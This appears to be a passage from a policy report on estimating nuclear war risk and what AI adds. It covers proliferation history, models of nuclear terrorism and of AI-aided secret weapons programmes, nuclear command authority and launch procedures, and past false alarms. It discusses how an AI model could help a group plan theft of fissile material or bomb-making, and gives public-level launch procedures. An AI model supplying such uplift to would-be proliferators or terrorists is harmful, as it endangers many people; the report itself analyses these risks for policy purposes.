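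In *Framing the Questions*, James Scouras reviews the Lugar survey and other estimates of nuclear risk and finds that they differ widely. He also considers projections a decade or more ahead inherently suspect, because the world changes too fast. On that view, the 5% estimate for 2045 is less useful than the 0.25% a year derived from it, applied to the next few years.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine methods for assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that direct evidence about both dangers is fundamentally lacking. Analysts can draw on near misses, war games, models and expert judgement, but a single figure for the overall risk may have "little or no policy relevance" if decision makers cannot take its uncertainty into account.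 The National Academies committee was more hopeful about narrower problems, where analysts can lay out the possible scenarios and see which gaps in the evidence could be filled.

Hellman would answer that even a crude figure is useful, because society could live with an annual risk of one in 100 million, about that of an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction, but not with a risk of 1%. A crude figure is enough to decide whether nuclear war deserves attention, and every central estimate above is far closer to 1% than to one in 100 million. But measuring what AI adds takes more precision. If AI raised the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, it would add 0.005 percentage points a year to a baseline of 0.05%, and 0.1 points to a baseline of 1%. The evidence doesn't rule out either baseline, though 1% is easier to defend for any use of a nuclear weapon than for a war that kills 10 million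 people.

The harm in the formula is also uncertain. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that the Defense Department's models of nuclear explosions focus on immediate military effects such as blast. They leave out the political and economic consequences and the climatic effects of smoke from burning cities, which could put hundreds of millions of people at risk of starvation.

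Over seven months of classified meetings, the same committee found few attempts in the US government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was an assessment by Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Its staff update the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" every day for each nuclear-armed adversary, and officials briefed the president on the assessment at least twice early in the Russia-Ukraine crisis. The assessment is qualitative, so it gives no value for $p_0$. Its scope also excludes accidental and inadvertent launches, minor conflicts, and the effects of emerging technologies, including AI.

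## How nuclear weapons spread and what AI changes

Each new nuclear-armed state adds a government that could start a nuclear war, and a terrorist group with a bomb would be harder to deter than a government. AI might help a state or a terrorist group get a nuclear weapon. To judge how much risk that adds, an analyst needs to know how fast nuclear weapons have spread without AI and what has slowed their spread.

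### Forecasts and the record

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). As a candidate in 1960, he had suggested that there could be 10, 15 or 20 by 1964. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the 1960 remark alongside a 1958 forecast of a rapid rise in nuclear powers by the mid-1960s.

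Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than that. By the end of the 1970s, China and Israel had joined the original four nuclear states, and India had tested a device. Pakistan and North Korea came later, bringing the total to nine. Five new nuclear states in 63 years is about one every 13 years, and there have been none since North Korea's first test in 2006.

The Cato Institute counts dozens of countries that had the technology and considered building a nuclear arsenal, many more than built one. Sweden, Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes, South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Most countries that could have built a bomb have not done so, so countries that AI makes capable will not necessarily build one either.

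Kennedy's warning is hard to score as a forecast because he gave no probability. It may also have helped prevent the spread it described, since the same fear led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probability forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nearly all the candidates were countries with a past or present weapons programme or the capacity for one. Four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation.

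The study scored forecasts with the Brier score, $(f-x)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Both groups overestimated the risk of proliferation, but specialists overestimated it less. Specialists also beat a formula that assigned every candidate the true average rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On a second topic, changes to national borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists.

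The evidence for this expertise is thinner than the thousands of individual forecasts suggest. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear under Tetlock's definition, and all three were obvious candidates. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to write zero. The results still justify trusting specialists over educated outsiders on which countries are likely to build a bomb, but they are a weaker guide to a future in which building or hiding one has become easier for everyone.

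### What has limited the spread

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. States that enrich uranium or separate plutonium need large plants or produce emissions that others can detect, but they can turn the material into a weapon in a small laboratory. The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this is why inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the material.

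Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body. Inspectors visit the sites, check records, and install seals and cameras. They mostly went where governments invited them, so they largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq that came to light in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which allows broader inspections, but only in states that consent to it.

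Export controls make it harder to buy specialised equipment, although the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got around them for years. Alliances reduce the motive to build a bomb. Germany, Japan and South Korea have the necessary industry, but they rely on American protection.

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, gives more weight to a lack of demand. He argues that few governments want nuclear weapons because they are expensive, militarily useless and of little advantage to most states that own them. If he is right, AI would add little to proliferation even if it made the bomb much easier to build, but it could add a good deal if difficulty and the fear of discovery are what hold governments back. Both explanations fit the slow spread since 1963, so the historical record isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

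### Iran and the loss of inspections

Iran is now the hardest case for the inspection system. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that morning, which the United States joined. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

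A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work have never started, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that he could not rule out diversion from peaceful use. Before the strikes, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The uranium is enriched to 60%, and a bomb needs about 90%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

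In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant that month. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

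None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of it repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But the loss of access makes a secret programme harder to rule out. AI did not cause that loss, so it belongs in the baseline for 2026. AI can't do much to make up for it either, because software that compares satellite images cannot count containers in a tunnel.

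### An early test of design knowledge

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the "Nth Country Experiment", which would now be called an uplift study. Its purpose was to find out whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined in 1965 before one of the original pair left. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

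By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. One of them later recalled that an official told him the weapon would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The experiment suggests that knowledge of weapon design was not the main barrier for a state, even in the 1960s. A government could get a workable design by hiring three good physicists to work from published sources. Making the fissile material took far more money and staff. The project's own report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, according to the National Security Archive. AI that replaced the three physicists would have saved such a programme very little.

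As an uplift study, the experiment was limited because it had only one team and no comparison group. Nobody built the weapon, so the physicists never faced the problems of manufacture, where much of the skill is *tacit knowledge*, learned by practice and mentoring rather than from documents. They were also unusually able. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and suggested that not just any three physicists could have produced the design. The experiment therefore does not rule out a large uplift for less talented people, who might get from an AI model the expertise that Livermore's recruits already had.

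### Two calculations of nuclear terrorism

A terrorist group cannot build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material or a finished weapon, or get one from a state. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) models this as a risk chain. In Bunn's example, two groups are capable of trying, and each has a 30% chance a year of making a serious attempt, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. He then estimates how likely a group is to choose each route and how likely each route is to work.

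| Route to a weapon or material | Chance of choosing it | Chance it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A state supplies it | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of acquisition. Bunn then gave the group a 40% chance of turning what it had acquired into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

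$$0.20\times0.4\times0.7=0.056,\qquad 1-(1-0.056)^{0.6}\approx0.034 .$$

This works out to a 3.4% chance of nuclear terrorism a year, or 29% over ten years. Bunn offered the inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to try others. Halving both the chance that each route works and the chance of making a usable bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8%.

Past cases provide some evidence about the number of attempts. Bunn counted three to six known cases in 15 years, which would mean that each of two groups made an attempt in 10% to 20% of years. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower rates, his formula gives a risk of 11% to 21% over ten years. He found no confirmed theft that terrorists had instigated, so past cases provide much less evidence about the chance of success.

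Mueller started from the difficulty of the whole operation. He listed 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, and supposed that the group had an even chance of overcoming each one:

$$0.5^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

If the chance of clearing each barrier is one in three, which he considered more realistic, the chance of clearing them all is about one in 3.5 billion. With even odds at each barrier, a hundred attempts would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a single success.

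Bunn's estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is nearly 59,000 times Mueller's more generous one. Their figures for the number of attempts are much closer, since Bunn expected six in a decade and Mueller allowed that one might imagine a dozen or so over a longer period. Almost the whole gap between their overall risk estimates therefore comes from the chance of success. A modest disagreement about each step is enough to produce that gap. If a group had an 87% chance of overcoming each of Mueller's 20 barriers instead of 50%, his method would give Bunn's 5.6%.

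Each probability in a risk chain has to be estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and a group competent enough to get past the first ten barriers is probably better than average at the next ten. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have even odds at each barrier, and one exceptional group has a 90% chance at each. The average chance at a single barrier is still only 50.4%, but a randomly chosen group has about a one in 800 chance of succeeding at all 20. Mueller acknowledged that his barriers might not be fully independent, but replied that even a thousandfold correction would leave a chance of one in 3.5 million. That result depends on his lower odds at each barrier; with even odds, the same correction gives about one in 1,000.

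Bunn's figures look high for a different reason: they assume a 20% chance of getting a weapon or its material, though no terrorist group is known to have done so. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2007) nevertheless called his calculation detailed and plausible, while noting that fissile material is difficult to acquire. If the chance of acquisition were 2%, the annual risk would be about 0.3%, which seems easier to defend than either Bunn's 3.4% or odds as long as Mueller's. The 20 years without an attack since Bunn published don't show that his estimate is wrong, because even at 3.4% a year there would be about a 50% chance of no attack in that time.

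### What AI could do for a terrorist group

Technical advice from an AI model would mainly affect the step at which a group turns stolen material into a working bomb, and it would not help a group that has no material. Bunn estimated the chance of success at this step at 40%. If perfect advice raised it to 100%, the annual risk would rise from 3.4% to about 8.6%, or about two and a half times as high. Advice could not raise the risk further, because the group would still have to get the material and deliver the bomb. If Bunn overestimated terrorists' skills and the true chance is 4%, AI could in principle multiply the risk 25 times, but from a much lower baseline.

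AI might also help with the theft itself. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for specialists in AI and nuclear security. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), participants were most concerned about the theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility. They thought AI could help attackers piece together scattered public information about a facility, plan an attack or deceive its staff. Nuclear operators have long published a lot about their work, partly because they assumed few people would bother to collect it all.

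In Bunn's model, the two kinds of theft account for 13 of the 20 percentage points in the chance of acquisition. If AI made both kinds 50% more likely to succeed, the annual risk would rise from 3.4% to about 4.5%. With a baseline ten times lower, the same help would add only about 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much current AI models would help with such a theft, so these figures show only how sensitive Bunn's model is to that help.

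The Forum concludes that the main bottleneck is access to material rather than hazardous knowledge, and that better security at nuclear sites may do more good than restrictions on AI models. This agrees with the Nth Country Experiment, but the workshops did not test it independently. The organisers left out weapons development because studying it requires classified information. They also looked at civilian facilities and malicious individuals or groups, not at governments with their own enrichment plants. The Forum's members are AI developers, so they have an interest in concluding that site security matters more than restrictions on models, although the physical argument for that conclusion is strong.

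Secrecy also limits what companies can publish about their own models. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American warhead stockpile, on a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The accuracy of such a classifier indicates how well a company can spot misuse, but not how much closer the model would bring a user to a weapon, which an estimate of added risk needs.

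### What AI could do for a state

Scarce material is less of an obstacle for a government, which can make its own if it has the time and can avoid being stopped. Allison and Herzog therefore model a race between technologies that help states build weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect them. They give the proliferators' capability, $P$, a starting value of 20, and the detectors' capability, $D$, a starting value of 50. These are index numbers without units, chosen to reflect the view that detectors are well ahead today. The probability of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap:

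$$\Pr(\text{detection})=0.1+\frac{0.9}{1+e^{0.4(P-D)}} .$$

The 0.1 sets a minimum 10% chance of discovery. $P$ grows quickly at first and levels off at 120, because even perfect designs do not remove the physical limits on producing material. $D$ rises in two steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

States begin secret attempts at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this by giving about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance each. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, and the chance of at least one, are then

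$$R=\int_0^{10}\lambda\,[1-\Pr(\text{detection})]\,dt,\qquad 1-e^{-R}.$$

In some versions of the model, $\lambda$ rises to as much as four times its normal value once proliferators have a large lead, because more governments are tempted to try. Other versions include a detection "moonshot" of three large improvements within six years. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

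| Scenario | Time for proliferators' capability to double | Steady rate of attempts | Temptation added | Temptation and moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 16% | 16% | close to 0% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless AI advances very fast. If it does, they expect more from export controls, restrictions on model weights and efforts to reduce governments' desire for nuclear weapons. They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a prediction.

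In the detection formula, the detection rate drops sharply as detectors fall behind proliferators. Detectors find 98% of attempts when they are ten points ahead and 12% when they are ten points behind. At the starting values, an attempt has less than a one in 100,000 chance of escaping notice, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Iraq, or with an agency that cannot find 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium. The results mostly reflect how early proliferators overtake detectors, which happens after 6.3 years with limited AI and about one year with transformative AI.

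For limited AI, the date when proliferators catch up depends heavily on the arbitrary starting values. If $P$ starts at 10 instead of 20, they don't catch up within the decade, and the 16% falls below 1%. The result for transformative AI only falls from 33% to 31%, but it depends on the assumption that states get better at hiding a weapons programme as fast as AI models improve. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because an enrichment plant does not become easier to hide at the same rate as models get better at physics.

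Some of the reported sensitivity tests also call for caution. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the expected number of undetected attempts when AI advances fastest, but under their formula the reduction is only about 6%.

AI could also help a state simply by speeding up its weapons programme, which would give others less time to find it. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies would discover a secret programme at a constant rate of 0.3 per year. A six-year programme would then have a 17% chance of finishing unnoticed, since $e^{-0.3\times6}\approx0.17$. If AI helped engineers finish in four years, the chance would rise to 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could make discovery less likely without helping to hide anything. Speeding up work on the weapon itself would help less if the enrichment plant still determined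 how long the programme took.

Whether AI would save a government that much time is uncertain. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they have with complex equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because many people already use it at work, so a government would not have to train specialists from nothing. Their argument is reasonable for calculation, design and planning, but weaker for building and running large plants, where the delays Montgomery has in mind arose. Those trying to detect a hidden programme can also use AI to search satellite images and trade records, but an international agency has to get its members to agree on new methods before it can rely on them.

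So the claim that AI adds little while fissile material stays scarce is convincing for terrorists, except where AI helps them steal the material. It is much less convincing for states that can already enrich uranium or separate plutonium. These states do not always need secrecy either. North Korea built its weapons although other governments knew about the programme, and Allison and Herzog's model of undetected attempts leaves out a state that races openly for a bomb.

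Even a sizeable effect on proliferation may add only modestly to the risk of nuclear war. In Allison and Herzog's model, the gap between limited and transformative AI is 17 percentage points over a decade if the rate of attempts stays steady. Experts surveyed in 2024 put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.25% a year and expected an Iranian bomb to raise it by half. If every one of the extra attempts produced a nuclear-armed state, and each new state raised the risk by that much, AI would raise the annual risk by about 0.02 percentage points by the end of the decade. If AI also tempted states into more attempts, the increase would be about 0.08 points.

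## Who can order a nuclear launch, and what restrains them

How much a nuclear-armed state adds to the risk of war depends partly on who can order a launch and who could stop them. *Command authority* is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons, along with the procedures for passing on and checking that order. Under *sole authority*, one leader may order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The American president has sole authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can give advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. The president may also order the use of nuclear weapons before an adversary has used them.

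The president's sole authority began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) uses declassified documents to show that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and that President Truman had little part in it. Truman took control of nuclear use in August 1945, and a 1948 policy paper put the president's power in writing. Later presidents allowed senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons from 1957 to 1968 if they could not reach the president. The last such permission, for air defence, ended in 1992.

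### How an order reaches a weapon

The American procedure assumes that the military has detected an attack and has to wake the president. It has five stages.

1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once, and ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers look for agreement between the two because a fault that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other.
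2. **Consultation.** Officers bring more and more senior people into a conference call, ending with the president. Advisers describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who stays near the president carries a book of prepared strike plans in a briefcase, the "football".
3. **Authentication.** The president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove his identity to the Pentagon's command centre. This code does not unlock any weapons.
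4. **Transmission.** The command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which gives the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
5. **Execution.** Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes and then act together. Land-based missiles can leave within about two minutes and submarine missiles within about 15. Nobody can recall them.

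A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

A president does not have to decide that quickly. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American submarines at sea could retaliate after an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the country need not rely on launching before enemy warheads land. But an attack might destroy land-based missiles still in their silos. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina argue that this pushes a president towards launching on a warning that may be false.

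No such deadline applies if a president orders a strike when no attack is under way. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that in this situation he would have asked why the president was calling and whether vital national interests were at stake. Military law obliges officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An order is unlawful if the strike is unnecessary, fails to distinguish military targets from civilians, or does disproportionate harm. Even so, the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Only a few senior officers would know enough to object, because a crew in an underground bunker cannot tell why the order came.

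The legal check is weaker in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million American ones. Weaver was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who behaved erratically in a war.

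### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

Governments want their nuclear weapons to work whenever a legitimate leader orders a launch, and never otherwise. These goals conflict because safeguards against a wrongful launch tend to make a legitimate one slower or less certain. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, uses the political scientist Peter Feaver's term for this conflict, the "always/never" dilemma.

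The most common safeguard is the two-person rule, under which at least two people must act together at critical steps. Many weapons also have coded locks, known as permissive action links, which keep a crew or a thief from using a weapon without a code from higher command. American submarines got a comparable lock only in 1997. British submarines have none, and the British government argues that they don't need one because a launch already requires so many people to act together.

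American land-based missiles show how designers balance the two aims. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and normally two crews must turn their keys to launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each crew has a 90% chance of surviving and acting on a real order, and a 0.1% chance of turning its keys without one. If the crews act independently, the results under different voting rules are:

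| Crews that must agree, out of five | Chance that a real order works | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 59% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring a second crew makes a wrongful launch 500 times less likely and barely reduces reliability. The true chance should be even lower, because the crews also need unlocking codes from outside.

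This protection depends on the crews making mistakes independently, and it does not apply to a reckless order from the president. Such an order is valid, so all five crews receive it at once, with the right codes. Even if each crew had a 50% chance of refusing, at least two of the five would turn their keys 81% of the time. The two-person rule and coded locks protect well against theft, accidents and rogue officers, but they do almost nothing to restrain a president with bad judgement.

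They don't cover every weapon that could start a crisis, either. In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan, according to the National Academies. It carried no nuclear warhead, but Pakistani officers could not have been sure of that while it was in the air.

### Other nuclear-armed states

The table follows Lewis and Tertrais, so most of it describes arrangements as outsiders understood them in 2019.

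| State | Who can order use | Who else takes part | If the leader is dead or out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Prime minister succeeds; Perimeter system |
| China | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Military staff relay the order | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official authenticate the order | Secret deputies; sealed letters on submarines |
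| France | President | Head of the president's military staff probably enters a second code | Secret successors |
| India | Prime minister, who chairs a political council | National security adviser may authenticate the order | Alternate command |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Ministers and military chiefs | Foreign minister, then other civilians |

Public sources often reveal who takes part in a launch decision but not whether that person could block it. Russia's president, defence minister and probably its chief of the General Staff have communication briefcases, and one authority on the Russian system says the three prepare the authorisation together. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether a launch requires the minister or the chief of the General Staff. In the United Kingdom, some historians have thought that the chief of the defence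 staff must add his own code, but former officials strongly deny it.

China has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles as a safeguard, possibly under a separate command. A submarine on patrol has to carry both, so China needs other controls as it sends more weapons to sea. In France, a separate security chain, which includes a special gendarmerie unit, verifies that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state that does not claim to have a two-person rule.

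Pakistan has changed its nuclear command arrangements since 2019, when Lewis and Tertrais described a committee of ministers and officers that would seek consensus and, failing that, vote. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well and gave him full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). In July 2026 the prime minister appointed a general as the first head of a new National Strategic Command.

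Indian news sites disagree about what this means. The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* says that the amendment fully centralises nuclear authority in Munir. The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026) says that the National Command Authority, still under the prime minister, retains the final say on nuclear use. The Quint describes the legal position more accurately, but the law may not determine who would prevail in a crisis. Chatham House notes that Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove Munir but only a simple majority to remove the prime minister.

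Russia's Perimeter system is meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills the country's leaders. Lewis and Tertrais list three conditions for its use: the Kremlin or the General Staff has switched the system on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost. Officers on duty can then launch rockets that transmit the launch order to the nuclear forces. People often confuse Perimeter with "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that planners imagined in the 1980s but never put into service.

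Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because a president who expects retaliation to happen anyway has less reason to launch in a hurry. But once someone has switched it on, a few officers with very little information may have to decide whether to fire. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, could look to them like the attack they are waiting for.

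### False alarms and near misses

On 9 November 1979, data simulating an attack got into the live warning computer, and screens in American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

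On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He could not be certain, but he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

In January 1995, a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights alarmed Russian radar crews. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow seriously considered a nuclear response.

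These cases can be read as evidence that the safeguards worked. That reading fits 1979 best, because the checks that exposed the error were there for that purpose. It is less convincing for 1983, when Petrov relied on his own judgement and another officer might have reported an attack. Even after such a report, the officer's superiors would have had to decide how to respond, and Soviet radars would have shown no missiles.

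Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave more weight to luck in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One is that good training, backup systems and learning from mistakes can make accidents extremely rare. The other is that complicated systems fail in ways nobody foresaw, extra safety devices create new ways to fail, and organisations hide their errors instead of learning from them. Sagan concluded that the second theory fitted the history of American nuclear forces better, although no accidental nuclear war had happened.

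One of his cases dates from 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. American radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon. Commanders waited, and nothing exploded. Simulated data also caused the 1979 alarm, so the organisation had still not learned to keep tests apart from real warnings.

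The 1962 case also matters for the risk models. In a crisis, officers rush new equipment into service and raise alert levels, so mistakes may become more frequent just when leaders are most likely to believe them. A model that treats false alarms and crises as unrelated will underestimate how often they coincide.

The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 all ended peacefully, but that is weak evidence about how dangerous they were. If each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 73% chance of avoiding war in all three. At 1% each, the chance would have been 97%. The details of each case are more informative, and they suggest that the American checks of 1979 depended much less on luck than the Soviet ones of 1983.

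### Officials who tried to add a check

In 1974 James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defence secretary, was so worried by Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told military officials to check any nuclear order with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The story rests largely on Schlesinger's later account. Knight-Boyle points out that even if it is accurate, the officers had no obligation to follow his instruction over a valid presidential order.

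In January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told officials in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump ordered a nuclear strike. Some people saw this as an attempt to insert himself into the launch process. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that his role was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications. By his account, he was reminding officers of existing procedure and did not claim a veto.

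These episodes show that senior officials may resist a president they consider unstable, but an analyst can't count on such officials being in office, or on officers siding with them in the few minutes available. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman call a safeguard based on military disobedience unreliable and constitutionally dangerous. It could also make officers hesitate over a legitimate order during a real attack.

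A more recent story should not count as evidence. In April 2026 a former CIA officer said that a general had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that the White House called the claim false and that nobody has corroborated it.

### Leaders in a risk estimate

Political scientists have found that whether a country seeks nuclear weapons is related to the kind of leader it has. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships, where one person dominates the government, were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. Personalist dictators have few colleagues who can refuse them and may see a bomb as protection against being overthrown from abroad. In *When Leaders Matter* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found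 that leaders who had once been rebels were also more likely to pursue them. They suggested that former rebels value national independence more and are less willing to rely on allies.

Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change these results considerably. Former rebels also often rule as personalist dictators, which makes the two influences hard to separate. More importantly, the studies are about seeking weapons, not using them, and a leader who wants a bomb in order to survive may be very reluctant to use it.

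There is almost no comparable evidence about using nuclear weapons. Truman is the only leader to have presided over their use in war, and even his role was limited. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that President Trump has many psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use. They are judging him from a distance, and no past cases show how much such characteristics raise the probability. People have also worried about earlier presidents' fitness. Knight-Boyle mentions Nixon's drinking, Kennedy's use of strong painkillers, and Reagan's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office.

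An analyst can still include the leader in a risk chain as a conditional probability, meaning the chance of an order given a crisis and given who holds office. Let $c$ be the yearly chance of a crisis in which the leader seriously considers using nuclear weapons first. Let $w_j$ be the chance that a leader of type $j$ is in office, $q_j$ the chance that such a leader then orders a strike, and $e_j$ the chance that others carry out the order. Then

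$$P(\text{first use in a year})=c\sum_j w_j\,q_j\,e_j .$$

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Such a crisis has a 2% chance each year, and the forces carry out every order. Nine in ten leaders are cautious and would order a strike in 2% of these crises, while one in ten is reckless and would order one in 20%.

| Who is in office | Yearly chance of first use |
|---|---|
| A cautious leader | 0.04% |
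| A reckless leader | 0.4% |
| Average over many leaders | 0.076% |

In this example, reckless leaders hold office a tenth of the time but account for 53% of the risk. The average suits a forecast covering several decades. For a forecast of next year, an analyst should use an estimate for the leaders in office, even though it will be more subjective.

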